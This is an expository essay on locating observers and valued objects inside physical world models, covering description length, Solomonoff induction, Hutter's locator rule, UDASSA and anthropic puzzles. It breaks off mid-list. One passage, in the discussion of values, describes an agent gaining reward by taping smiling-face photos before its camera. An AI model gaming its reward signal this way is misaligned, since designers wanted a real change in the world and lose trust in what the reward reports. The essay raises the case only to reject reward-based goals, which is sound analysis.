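# Description length and the location of observers and valued objects in a physical world model

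## What does it mean to find an observer inside a model of the world?

A bridge rule connects the states of a physical world model with an agent's experiences, or with the objects that the agent's values are about. Physics supplies no such rule. A theory of particles and fields, together with the starting conditions, may determine everything that happens without specifying which particles make up the person who holds the theory. Some philosophers and computer scientists measure the information needed to specify a bridge rule by the length of the shortest computer program that implements it. A few also treat that length as a guide to who one should expect to be, and even to what one should care about.

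Suppose a robot with a camera has a complete simulation of its world, stored as a very long string of bits that gives the state of every particle at every time step. It also has the camera's record, a much shorter string. Because the simulation is complete, it includes the camera, but none of its bits are labeled "camera". Before the robot can check the simulation against the record, or use it to predict the next frame, it must specify which bits of the simulation are the camera's and how to read them.

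Searching the simulation for a matching string is not enough. In a random-looking history of 2^40 bits (about a trillion), any given string of 30 bits appears about a thousand times by chance. Other matches are not accidental, such as those in the memory chip that stores the frames or on the screen that displays them. A usable bridge rule would be something like this: go to these coordinates, find the sensor chip, and read a highly charged cell as 1 and any other cell as 0, row by row, thirty times a second. This rule keeps working when the next frame arrives, whereas a chance match gets the next bit right about half the time.

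The rule must also be reasonably short. With no limit on its length, it could be a huge table that extracts the whole camera record from the vibrations of a brick. But if the rule had to be trivial, the best world model would contain only camera frames. So the complexity of the physics trades off against the complexity of the rule, and comparing them requires a common scale.

### Agents outside physics and agents inside it

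The robot could try to do without physics by treating the camera record as a stream of bits from outside and looking for whatever pattern best predicts the next bit. Such an agent is usually called Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate things that interact. A Cartesian agent and its environment exchange only bits. The alternative is an agent that models itself as part of physics, as a machine inside the simulation. The problem of naturalized induction is how such an agent should learn from experience.

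*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) shows why the difference matters with a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent may take one prize, or it may try to crack the box open and take all ten, which requires an enormous computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gives off too much heat. The payoff is therefore 0, 1 or 10, depending on how hot the agent's own processor runs. A Cartesian model cannot represent this dependence, because two agents that send the same outputs may run at different temperatures. An embedded robot could look up the temperature in its simulation if it knew which piece of matter was its processor. Identifying the processor also takes a bridge rule, this time from the model to the robot's hardware.

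### Description length and the universal distribution

The common scale for theories and bridge rules comes from the theory of computation. A program, in this setting, is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a computer reads as instructions. Fix one universal computer U, meaning one that can run the programs of any other computer once a fixed preamble has described that computer to it. This is the reference machine. The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

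K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million 1s has a small K, because "print 1 a million times" is a short instruction. A typical string of a million coin flips has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The conditional length K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when U also receives a second string y, which doesn't count toward the program's length. In the robot's case, y is the simulation, x is the camera record, and a bridge rule is a program that computes x from y.

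The programs have to be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, but adding 11 would change that, because 110 begins with 11. A machine that reads a prefix-free program bit by bit can stop at the end without an end marker. It also follows that the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs never exceeds 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. For the set above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

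Thanks to that bound, lengths can serve as probabilities. Feed the reference machine with fair coin flips. The chance that the flips begin with a particular program p is 2^(−length(p)), so the chance that the machine outputs x is

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p with U(p) = x

This is the universal distribution, m. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) motivates it with a string of one hundred 1s. Coin flips produce that string directly with a chance of about 10^(−30), the same as for any other string of one hundred bits, but anyone who came across it would suspect a simple process behind it. The universal distribution reflects this by giving more weight to strings that short programs can print. If a 20-bit program prints the string, m gives it a weight of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

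Leonid Levin proved that an object's weight, m(x), equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length of the object's shortest program. The shortest program therefore largely determines the weight, and each bit saved doubles that program's contribution. If one object has a description length of 300 bits and another 310, their shortest programs contribute 2^(−300) and 2^(−310), a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. The first object thus gets about 1,024 times the weight of the second. This figure is approximate because the constant factor affects the full sums over all programs.

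*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the invariance theorem for universal prefix-free machines. Under this theorem, the values of K(x) on any two such machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x, though the constant may be large enough to outweigh the difference in length between short programs. No general method can compute K or m, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt. One can only approach m from below, by running more programs for longer. Both serve as ideal standards that practical methods may approximate.

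### Solomonoff induction and the missing bridge

Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal distribution in the 1960s and built an idealized predictor on it, called Solomonoff induction. It starts by giving every program that emits bits a weight of 2^(−length). After each observation, it discards the programs whose output disagrees and predicts the next bit using the weights of those that remain. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 20 bits that continues with a 0 and one of 23 bits that continues with a 1. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives the 0 a probability of 8/9.

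The method is very powerful at predicting bits. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process μ generates the bits, the predictor's total expected squared error over the entire future is at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, where K(μ) is the description length of μ in bits. For a description length of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. Because the total is finite over an endless future, the expected errors must shrink toward zero.

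But μ in this theorem is the process that generates the agent's observations, not the world itself. Bensinger's series of posts *Naturalized Induction* presents Solomonoff induction as the standard idealization of Cartesian induction. Vanessa Kosoy, who has worked on an alternative, described a consequence in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. For a Cartesian agent, the laws of physics are not a valid hypothesis, because they describe quantum fields and the agent needs predictions about pixels. A valid hypothesis consists of the laws plus a translation from fields to pixels, and the translation is far longer than the equations. Kosoy takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong, because the reason to favour short programs was that the truth was expected to be short, and this hypothesis is long.

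Her example of the damage fits the robot well. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds except when all the pixels are black, at which point a fundamental constant of nature changes. This is absurd as physics, because the exception would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe and tie a law of nature to it. But for a Cartesian agent, "all pixels are black" is a simple condition on its own input, so including it adds little to the description length. If the extra clause takes 15 bits, the hypothesis starts with about 1/33,000 of the weight of ordinary physics, while a physicist would give it practically none. Lifting the towel would refute many versions of the hypothesis, but those that predict the same later frames as ordinary physics would keep their weight.

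A predictor is hard to place inside the world it models, because an embedded agent has to reason about a world that it cannot compute. A Solomonoff predictor can handle every computable environment because it uses more computation than any of them. Soares considers a limited version that admits only programs below a certain length and with at most t steps between observations. Running all those programs takes the predictor more than t steps per observation, so the world that contains it also takes more than t steps. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

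Soares also lists what a proper statement of naturalized induction still needs. One requirement is a set of possible worlds that contain the agent, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. It also needs a way to score the agent's learning when the environment can alter the agent, and a simplicity weighting over possible realities rather than over streams of bits. When he discusses how an embedded agent should act, he also asks the question that the robot began with, "how is the agent located in that environment?"

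### Observer-moments and the rules for self-location

Suppose the robot finds two cameras in its simulation with identical records. It then knows everything about the world but still doesn't know which camera is its own. A common way to handle this uncertainty is to divide each observer's life into observer-moments, brief stretches of equal length. This unit is useful because an observer can be unsure of the time as well as of its identity. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any point he should give a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room, because two thirds of his observer-moments occur there.

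Two rules dominate the literature. Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers reason as if they were drawn at random from their reference class, the set of all observers (or observer-moments) they count as relevantly like themselves. This favours worlds in which a large fraction of that class shares their evidence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), observers treat their own existence as evidence for worlds that contain many observers. In Carlsmith's formulation (*A Stranger Priority?*, 2022), each possible world gains weight in proportion to the number of people in it who share the observer's evidence.

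SSA and SIA give different probabilities in Bostrom's incubator case. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, and each man knows the set-up. Under SSA, a man in the dark gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black, he lowers this to 1/3, because a black beard was certain on tails but had only a 1/2 chance on heads. Under SIA, he starts at 2/3, because heads creates twice as many people in his position, and seeing a black beard lowers this to 1/2. Bostrom rejects SIA, while Carlsmith argues that it is better than SSA.

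The dispute is about how to weigh whole worlds against each other. Within a single world, both rules, as Carlsmith sets them out, follow a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to observers with the same evidence. Suppose one of the robot's two cameras is in plain view and the other is among a trillion similar machines, so that pointing to it takes many more bits. Under both rules, the robot should still split its probability evenly between them.

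### The same problem for values

An agent may also need a bridge rule to know what it wants. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its current model of the world, or ontology. In his example, an agent with a classical model of physics tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the old goal no longer assigns a value to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

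Soares reaches the same difficulty with the goal of making diamond, chosen to be as objective as possible. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the agent's world model is a program that may represent matter in any way at all, so somebody or something has to find the carbon in the program's internal state.

One could avoid the search by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting, works this way and maximizes a reward signal. De Blanc and Soares both reject this approach, for a reason that seems sound. The designers wanted a change in the world, but if the robot's reward depends on smiling faces in the camera image, it can earn the reward by taping a photograph of smiling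 faces in front of the lens, without making anyone happier.

So the goal has to refer to the world, and the agent must carry the reference over when it changes models. In de Blanc's notation, a utility function U gives a number to each state of the old model O₀, so the agent can't apply it to states of the new model O₁ until it has a map from O₁ back to O₀. De Blanc offers a provisional way to compute such a map for small models. Soares expects that an accurate quantum model will contain something that corresponds to atoms, much as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water, but that the correspondence will be convoluted and full of edge cases. The word "water" had edge cases too. It covered rivers and rain, and after chemists found a formula for water, people still had to decide whether steam, or the water bound up in a crystal, was what they had cared about.

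## Why should a theory pay for the observer's location?

A theory of everything should include the bridge rule, rather than leaving it to whoever builds the robot. Otherwise, the theory only has to be a short program whose output contains everything anyone has observed. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010) showed that a program far shorter than any known physics meets this standard and is useless.

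The program writes the whole numbers in binary, one after another, without gaps. The numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and 111 give 11011100101110111, and the string continues forever. If the complete history of the universe, down to every particle, were coded as a finite binary string u, the program would eventually write it, because u read as a binary number is one of the whole numbers. The program would also write the history of every other possible universe. If a theory only had to contain the observations, no theory could improve on this program.

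But it predicts nothing. Every block of n digits occurs in the string with the same frequency, 2^(−n), so the robot's camera record occurs infinitely often, and 0 follows it as often as 1 does. The robot could predict the next frame if it knew where in the string it was. In Hutter's example, an observer who knows they are at the center of the universe 001011011 can predict that they will see 0010 to the left and 1011 to the right.

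The problem is that the address of the universe u in the list is as long as u itself. The eleventh entry, for example, is 1011, which is eleven in binary, so giving its address means writing out the whole entry. Hutter calls such a theory a "theory of nothing". An endless series of coin tosses would be another, and so would the binary digits of the square root of 2 if, as mathematicians believe, they contain every block of a given length equally often.

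Milder cases occur in serious cosmology. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed that every black hole produces a new universe with different properties. This explains why a universe like ours exists, but it predicts little about ours until someone specifies which universe we are in. The same problem can arise with only one universe. We can read the counting string as a single world in which everything happens somewhere, and even a perfect description of that world doesn't help observers predict what they will see unless they know where in it they are.

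### The selection rule

Hutter's remedy is to make the locator part of the theory and to count its length. A complete theory is then a pair of programs for the reference machine, which he writes as UTM. The world program q outputs the history of the world, u = UTM(q). The locator s takes that history as an extra input and outputs the observer's data:

o = UTM(s, UTM(q))

To avoid disputes about human minds, he takes a video camera as the observer, perhaps one mounted on a robot. The locator has to specify everything needed to get the camera's file from the world, including the camera's position, the direction it faces and how it turns light into bits. The world program may run forever, and the locator reads as much of the world's history as it needs.

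Suppose the camera has recorded t bits so far. The rule keeps only the pairs (q, s) whose first t bits of output match the record exactly. Among those it selects the pair with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s)

and the output of that pair beyond bit t is the forecast. A match with the past is not enough on its own, because for any theory one can construct a rival that agrees with it until tonight and departs from it tomorrow. The rival needs extra bits to state the date and the change, so it loses. Nor is it enough to minimize the length of q alone, since the counting program would win.

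Actual theories are incomplete and contain errors, so Hutter adds a third item, a table b of all the bits that the theory leaves out or gets wrong, and minimizes Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s). If a theory gives only probabilities, the table shrinks to −log₂ P(o) bits, where P(o) is the theory's probability for the actual record. A record with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits.

His example is a sequence that looks like coin flips but consists of the binary digits of π. The coin-flip theory is a very short program, but it needs one more bit for every digit. The program that computes π is longer but needs no further bits, so it gives the shorter total description once the sequence is long enough.

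### What an address costs

The rule would be awkward for modern science if locating an observer in a large universe took too many bits. Hutter estimated the number needed to locate one person. He put the number of stars today at about 10^11 × 10^11. The universe is about 14 billion years old and an average star lasts perhaps 5 billion, so he multiplied by three to cover all the stars that have ever existed. If the locator sorts the stars by when they formed, the Sun's place in the list is a number up to 3 × 10^22, which takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth from 8 planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person from 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits.

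Hutter calls such additions to a theory's length tiny next to the difference in predictive power between theories of small worlds and theories of large ones. They are also small next to the length of the physics. To compare the standard model of particle physics with string theory, he made a rough guess at the length of a program for known physics. The equations of the standard model and of gravity, with their twenty or so measured constants, fill about a page. The definitions of the symbols fill another, and the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets fills a third. A program that turns all this into a simulation might take ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes. That is 160,000 bits, so the 111 bits of the address add less than a tenth of one percent. Hutter suspects that the shortest such program may be only a tenth as long, in which case the address would still add less than one percent.

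An address is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. A universe with a thousand times as many stars would add 10 bits. A small child who believes it is the center of the world needs no address. Learning that it is one person among billions adds 33 bits, moving from an Earth-centered to a Sun-centered system adds 3, and discovering the other stars and galaxies adds 75. Each step leaves a question unanswered, such as why one is this person or lives on this planet, but the theories predict far more. With the counting program, the gain in prediction does not make up for the length of the address, because there are as many places to choose from as there are possible universes.

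The 111 bits only give a position in a sorted list of stars, and the simulation contains no such list and no labels marking anything as a star. The locator therefore also needs instructions for recognizing stars, planets and people, and for reading a person's nerve signals. Hutter notes that coordinates in space and time would also work, but would take somewhat more bits. Specifying a position to the nearest meter and a time to the nearest second within the observable universe takes about 330 bits. Coordinates avoid the search for stars, but the locator must still interpret the matter at that spot. Kosoy's complaint that the translation from fields to pixels is far longer than the equations is about this interpretation, so it does not conflict with Hutter's figure. Neither measured the length of the translation. Hutter's estimate also leaves out the chance events of quantum physics, which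 may add far more bits than the address does.

### Earth-centered and Sun-centered astronomy

A simpler world sometimes requires a longer locator. Hutter takes as the record all the astronomical tables that existed in the year 1600, which give the positions of the planets as people see them from the Earth. A geocentric world program, q_G, outputs these positions almost directly, so its locator, s_G, has little to do. A heliocentric program, q_H, outputs orbits around the Sun. Its locator, s_H, has to convert every position into a direction in the Earth's sky. If both theories fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one is better exactly when

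Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G)

In words, the saving in the world program has to exceed the extra length of the locator.

Because we watch from a moving Earth, the Earth's yearly motion appears in the path of every planet. Ptolemy's geocentric system had to build that motion into each planet's circles separately, whereas the heliocentric program describes it once and the locator subtracts it wherever needed. This should save many bits. As an invented example, suppose that describing the Earth's motion takes 100 bits and that the conversion adds 150 bits to the locator. For the five planets known in 1600, the geocentric program needs 500 bits to describe the motion five times. The heliocentric program needs 250 bits, including the addition to the locator, so it is 250 bits shorter. Hutter calls the heliocentric model much simpler but does not count its bits.

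The count would have mattered most in Copernicus's time, when his model predicted no better than Ptolemy's. Kepler's refinements later made the heliocentric model more accurate, which shortened its table of errors. If the geocentric theory needed three more bits to correct each of 10,000 recorded positions, its table would be 30,000 bits longer, which is more than any plausible difference between the locators.

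### Running every computable universe

Some scientists take seriously a proposal that lies between ordinary physics and the counting program. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs all computable universes on one big computer. A universe is computable in his sense if it evolves in discrete steps and a finite number of bits describes each state. The computer gives every second step to the first program in the list of all possible programs, every second of the remaining steps to the next program, and so on. It therefore eventually carries out every step of every universe, although some universes progress very slowly. This technique is called dovetailing, and it needs only a short program.

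Schmidhuber argued that computing every universe takes a shorter program than computing just one. There are 2^n possible histories of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one history in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the history itself, and the shortest program for a typical history is about as long as the history. If our world contains true randomness, a program for our history alone has to store the outcome of every random event, while a program that computes every universe stores none of them because it produces all the outcomes.

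Hutter's rule cancels this saving. Let q̌ be the program that runs all the universes, and take any ordinary theory (q, s). To use q̌ for prediction, the locator has to say which universe to look at, and the obvious way to do that is to quote q. The new locator is therefore a string of three parts, r, q and s, where r is a short fixed routine that extracts the history of q from the jumble of all histories. Hutter obtains

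Length(q̌) + Length(rqs) = Length(q) + Length(s) + constant

where the constant covers q̌ and r and is the same for every theory. The physics has moved from the world program into the locator at its full length, including the record of any random events. Running all universes thus gains nothing in the total, but it loses no more than a constant either. Whatever theory physicists arrive at, the universal version is only slightly longer. Hutter sees this as an advantage for someone who has not yet made any observations, since a particular theory may turn out to be wrong, while the collection of all computable universes contains ours if ours is computable at all.

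The same construction works for the counting program, though Hutter does not mention this. The locator is a program, so it can ignore the counting string, run q to compute u, and then apply s. The total is again Length(q) + Length(s) plus a constant. Hutter says that the locator contains the whole string u, which turns the shortest theory of everything into the longest complete one, but the locator does not have to spell out u digit by digit. In its shortest form, the counting theory is ordinary physics with a useless string attached. It makes the same predictions and is longer only by the few bits needed to generate that string.

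So the rule stops anyone from getting predictions without counting the length of the physics, but it does little to settle how much of the total description is "world" and how much is "locator". One could even leave the world program empty and put everything into the locator, almost without lengthening the total description. Hutter touches on this when he suggests that a nontrivial q in the best pair might count as evidence that an objective reality exists. That evidence would be weak if the best pair were only a few bits shorter than the version with no world. *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (Hutter, 2011), a later summary, keeps the argument and calls locating the observer "necessary and sufficient" to avoid theories of nothing. That seems right for prediction, but measuring how many bits it takes to locate a particular observer requires a firm line between the world and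 the locator, which the rule does not supply.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The point was already more than ten years old when Hutter wrote that he had not seen theories like the counting program discussed before. In January 1998 Hal Finney and Wei Dai, who both wrote often about such questions on mailing lists, came across Schmidhuber's paper. Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, found the paper's ideas similar and complementary to those of the physicist Max Tegmark, who had independently proposed that all possible universes exist.

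A year later, a message titled *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* considered a very simple program whose output contains, somewhere, a universe with minds in it. The message proposed counting the information needed to locate a mind in the output as well as the information needed to create it. The program is tiny, but a pointer to the right place in its output is huge, so the program contributes very little to the total. The message applied the same idea inside our own universe. A vat of water holds so many molecules that some selection of their collisions matches the pattern of a person's consciousness, just as some table will extract the robot's camera record from a brick. Nearly all the information is again in the selection. The wiki page *UDASSA* credits Dai with first proposing the theory of observers that grew out of this way of counting.

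Later in 1999, someone objected to Schmidhuber that the program that runs everything is very short, so it must be the most likely universe to live in. Schmidhuber (1999), in *Re: Turing vs math*, replied that the information content of a universe is the length of the shortest program that computes that universe "and nothing else". He wrote that the digits of π contain the beginning of every universe, but that singling out one of them takes additional bits, which must be counted.

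This reply counts the information needed to find a universe, but not the information needed to find a person within it. A year later, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* left the same gap. In it, Schmidhuber asked which universe an observer should expect to be in, and gave a universe the value 1 if the observer lives in it and 0 if not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in a particular universe with the value 1 is then proportional to its prior probability. Two universes with equal priors therefore count equally, even if the observer is easy to find in one and lost among trillions of others in the other. Hutter, who presents his work as a formal extension of Schmidhuber's, adds the locator within the universe.

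### Why a bit of address should weigh as much as a bit of physics

The rule adds the two lengths as if a bit of one were equivalent to a bit of the other, which needs a justification. Hutter offers one for preferring short programs in general. He assumes that all computable universes exist, and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program of up to L bits, where L is very large. Long programs far outnumber short ones, but many of them are short programs with extra bits at the end that the machine never reads. A program of l bits has about 2^(L−l) such versions within the limit, so a program that is 10 bits shorter than its rival has about 1,024 times as many. A theorem of algorithmic information theory ensures that programs of other kinds do not change this ratio by much. We are therefore most likely to be in the simplest universe that fits our observations.

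Hutter contrasts this with Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which requires a reference class of observers. Hutter's version draws from all programs and all locations, "living or dead", so nobody has to decide who counts as an observer. Instead, it rules out any location that doesn't produce the same record as ours.

The proof, however, covers only an observer who sees the entire universe. Hutter simplifies it by setting the locator to the trivial program that copies its input, so it compares only worlds, not places within a world. He extends it by assuming that the locator is chosen at random in the same way as the world program. That is a substantial assumption, as the robot with two identical cameras in its simulation shows. Locating the camera among a trillion similar machines takes about 40 more bits than locating the one in plain view. The physics and the records are the same for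 both, yet Hutter's rule selects the theory in which the robot has the camera in plain view, and forecasts the next frame from there. If the world program is the same length either way, only the assumption about random locators favors one camera over the other, and a defender of indifference between observers with the same evidence has no reason to grant it.

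## How does a short description become a measure of how much an observer exists?

UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") builds a theory of observers on the assumption that Hutter needed, that nature picks locators at random like programs. It holds that people should regard their present observer-moment as a random draw from the universal distribution. The observer-moment is a string of bits, such as a scan of a brain in some standard format, and its measure is the chance that a random program outputs that string. UDASSA therefore uses program length to estimate which observer one is likely to be, whereas Hutter used it to choose between theories. Some of UDASSA's supporters interpret an observer-moment's measure as the degree to which that observer exists.

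### From a mailing list to a theory

In January 1998 Wei Dai invited people to join *the "everything" mailing list* (1998), a forum for the idea that all possible universes exist. He suggested discussing, among other topics, what probability to give each universe one might be in. In June, in *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) set out four ways to distribute probability over "observer-instants". One was to write each observer-instant as a finite string of bits and make its probability proportional to the string's weight in the universal distribution. This is UDASSA before it had that name, although Dai offered it only as a candidate.

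*Timeline of Wei Dai publications* gives the proposal its usual, later date of January 21, 1999, in a thread that Dai had opened a week earlier with a puzzle. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, imagined one computer running an AI program while a second computer merely copies the first one's state after every operation. The second machine doubles the amount of conscious experience if experience depends on information, but adds none if it depends on computation. UDASSA favors the information view, because a locator can read the state from either machine's memory.

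Hal Finney wrote the message about the vat of water nine days after the proposal. He pointed out that "is this system conscious?" no longer had a yes-or-no answer, and that one asks instead how much a system contributes to a given mind. He found it odd that surrounding noise should lower the contribution, since noise around a mind doesn't make it less conscious. He accepted this because favoring minds that short programs produce seemed at least as odd. He also saw that one could penalize programs for long running times or large outputs, and knew of no unique way to choose.

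Finney (2005) later condensed the view into a few pages in *UD + ASSA*, which he reworked as *Summary of UDASSA*. In April 2011, the computer scientist Paul Christiano independently proposed the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, and added a note crediting Dai after Dai replied. Christiano used the name UDASSA in a second post nine days later. By then Dai had abandoned the view for an approach to decisions that does not use such probabilities.

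### The measure of an observer-moment

Let the string x encode an observer-moment. The observer-moment's measure is m(x), the weight of x in the universal distribution, which is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that output x.

Most strings encode nothing like an observer, and short strings have the highest measure. Finney admitted that the view seems to suggest "you might be a table, or the number 3". He proposed considering only objects similar to ourselves in nature and complexity. If O is the set of such objects, the probability of being x is m(x) divided by the total measure of O. This probability depends on the choice of O, but the ratio of the probabilities of two observer-moments x and y is always m(x)/m(y).

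"Absolute" means that the draw is from all observer-moments, not only from those that could follow the present one. The definition therefore gives no probability for what a person will experience next. Dai set that question aside in 1998 because nobody can test the answer, since a person only ever has their present experience and memories. Finney, however, wrote that someone who faces either a high-measure or a low-measure future should expect the high-measure one.

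Many of the programs that output x consist of a world program q followed by a locator s. The weight of such a program is a product:

2^(−(length(q) + length(s))) = 2^(−length(q)) × 2^(−length(s))

Now add up all the programs that generate the same world w, and all the locators that find x in it. Apart from a constant factor for the routine that joins the two parts, the world w contributes

m(w) × m(x | w)

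to the measure of x. The factor m(w) is the world's own weight, and m(x | w) is the chance that a random locator, with w as its input, outputs x. Finney suspected that two-part programs of this kind supply most of the measure of observers like us.

Hutter's rule selects the single best pair of programs, whereas UDASSA adds up the contributions of all pairs. Suppose world A has a 100-bit program and contains experience x in two places, each with a 50-bit locator. World B has a 103-bit program and contains x once, also with a 50-bit locator. Counting only these programs, A contributes 2 × 2^(−150), which is 16 × 2^(−153), and B contributes 2^(−153). Someone having experience x should therefore assign A probability 16/17. The sum also removes one difficulty with Hutter's rule, because m(x) is defined in terms of whole programs and so doesn't depend on where the world program ends and the locator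 begins.

### Counting observers equally instead

The more common method first weights worlds by their simplicity and then treats the observers within each world equally. In his post, Christiano objects to switching methods halfway and proposes "to instead apply a complexity prior to our experiences directly".

Dai's 1998 list contains two versions of the two-step method. In the equal-shares version, the observer-moments of a world divide its weight m(w) evenly, so each of N gets m(w)/N. This is the self-sampling assumption with all observer-moments in the reference class. In the head-count version, every observer-moment gets the full weight of its world, so a world's total grows with its population, as under the self-indication assumption. Dai immediately rejected the head count because worlds with very many observers would dominate. Thirty extra bits of description reduce a world's weight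 by a factor of about a billion, but they can increase its population by far more. Neither version works for a world with infinitely many observers, since they would require dividing or multiplying by infinity.

UDASSA differs from both because it responds to how densely observers fill a world. Suppose three worlds have equally long programs, and a locator is simply the address of a place, with all addresses in a world the same length. Taking the weight of each world program as 1, the total weight of all the observers in each world is:

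| World | Places | Observers | Equal shares | Head count | UDASSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and full | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Small and nearly empty | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Large and nearly empty | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |

In the last column, the weight is the fraction of addresses that lead to an observer. Finney similarly described the second factor in the measure as the fraction of a universe's resources that goes into the observer-moment. Real locators can use a distinguishing feature instead of an address. For example, "the only observer" would identify the inhabitant of the second world without a 10-bit address.

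UDASSA depends less than equal shares does on who counts as an observer, which Dai saw as an advantage. Suppose one world contains ten people and another contains ten people and ninety cats. Under equal shares, counting the cats as observers cuts the weight of each person in the second world to a tenth, so a person is much less likely to find themselves there. Under UDASSA, counting the cats doesn't change the people's locators. The disadvantage is that UDASSA treats identical observers unequally. It favors the robot's camera in plain view over an identical one among a trillion similar machines by about a trillion to one.

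### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty puzzle shows how much depends on the locators. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same to her. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always expected to wake. Others answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

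Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* works out the answer both ways. If all three awakenings have equally long descriptions, they have equal measure, and the probability of heads is 1/3. This would happen if the locator always had to specify the day. One bit would give the coin's result and another the day, making four combinations with a weight of 1/4 each. The woman is asleep on Tuesday if the coin lands heads, so that combination is excluded, leaving three awakenings of equal weight.

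But perhaps the locator can just look for the time when Beauty is awake. On heads there is only one such time, so the coin's result is enough. On tails the locator needs another bit to tell Monday from Tuesday. The heads awakening then has a weight of 1/2 and the tails awakenings 1/4 each, so heads gets 1/2. In general, if each tails awakening takes e more bits to describe than the heads awakening,

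P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 2 × 2^(−e))

which is 1/3 for e = 0, 1/2 for e = 1 and 2/3 for e = 2. Rice does not know which value of e is right. Nothing in the definition of UDASSA settles it, so two people who both accept the theory can disagree about Sleeping Beauty as much as people who reject it.

Rice also questions the calculation itself. Beauty can't tell the awakenings apart, so all three may be the same string, and we can't tell how the coin landed from the measure of one string. The example of worlds A and B suggests a way around this. The string's measure is a sum over programs, and the probability of heads is the share that comes from programs in which the coin lands heads. This gives the same fractions as before.

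*Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) approaches the puzzle through Beauty's decisions instead of her probabilities. Suppose she can buy a ticket at every awakening that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up her winnings over both days, she gains on average at any price below 2/3 of a dollar, since tails lets her win twice. If she cares only about the result of one purchase per coin toss, her limit is 1/2 of a dollar. The two limits come from different ways of valuing the awakenings, although they look like different beliefs about the coin.

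### Existence and care

The measure of an observer-moment can be read in two ways. It can be a fact about the world, the degree to which the observer-moment exists. Finney's summary describes it as "the beginning and ending of my ontology", and *Computability of consciousness*, a 1999 message, describes Dai's idea as a way to say how likely a given consciousness was to exist. Measure can also be the weight an agent gives to an observer-moment when making decisions, in which case it describes the agent's values.

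If measure is a degree of existence, it should help explain why an observer is one being rather than another. Finney's message of January 27, 1999, quotes Dai's suggestion that Finney is Finney and not "some bug-eyed alien" because Finney has the larger measure. Dai compared this to a hand of cards. The odds in the deck help explain why a player holds a certain hand, although they are no use to a player who has already seen it. Finney then asked what a change in measure would feel like. If someone took a detailed X-ray of his brain, that instant would gain a copy, so its measure would rise and then fall an instant later. Dai replied that nobody can directly experience their own measure, just as nobody would notice their neurons being gradually replaced with simulated ones. This makes it consistent to treat measure as a degree of existence, but it also means that introspection can't provide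 evidence for doing so.

Christiano leans toward the other reading. In the discussion below his post, he explains that he wants a probability distribution over observer-moments because his preferences are about experiences and require one. A participant in *i like simplicity but not that much* reports caring about possible observers roughly as they would if some "reality fluid" made simpler ones more real. The two readings can therefore lead to the same choices. But if measure is a degree of existence, it has a true value, so two reference machines that assign different values can't both be right. People who read measure as care can choose the machine that suits their values, and they don't have to weigh observers by exactly 2^(−length). However, caring little about observers who are hard to locate doesn't give anyone a reason to be surprised at being one of them.

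### Finney's predictions

Finney wanted more than explanations. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, listed eight predictions, all of which depend on measure being a guide to what one should expect:

1. A relatively simple program can express the laws of physics and the initial conditions.
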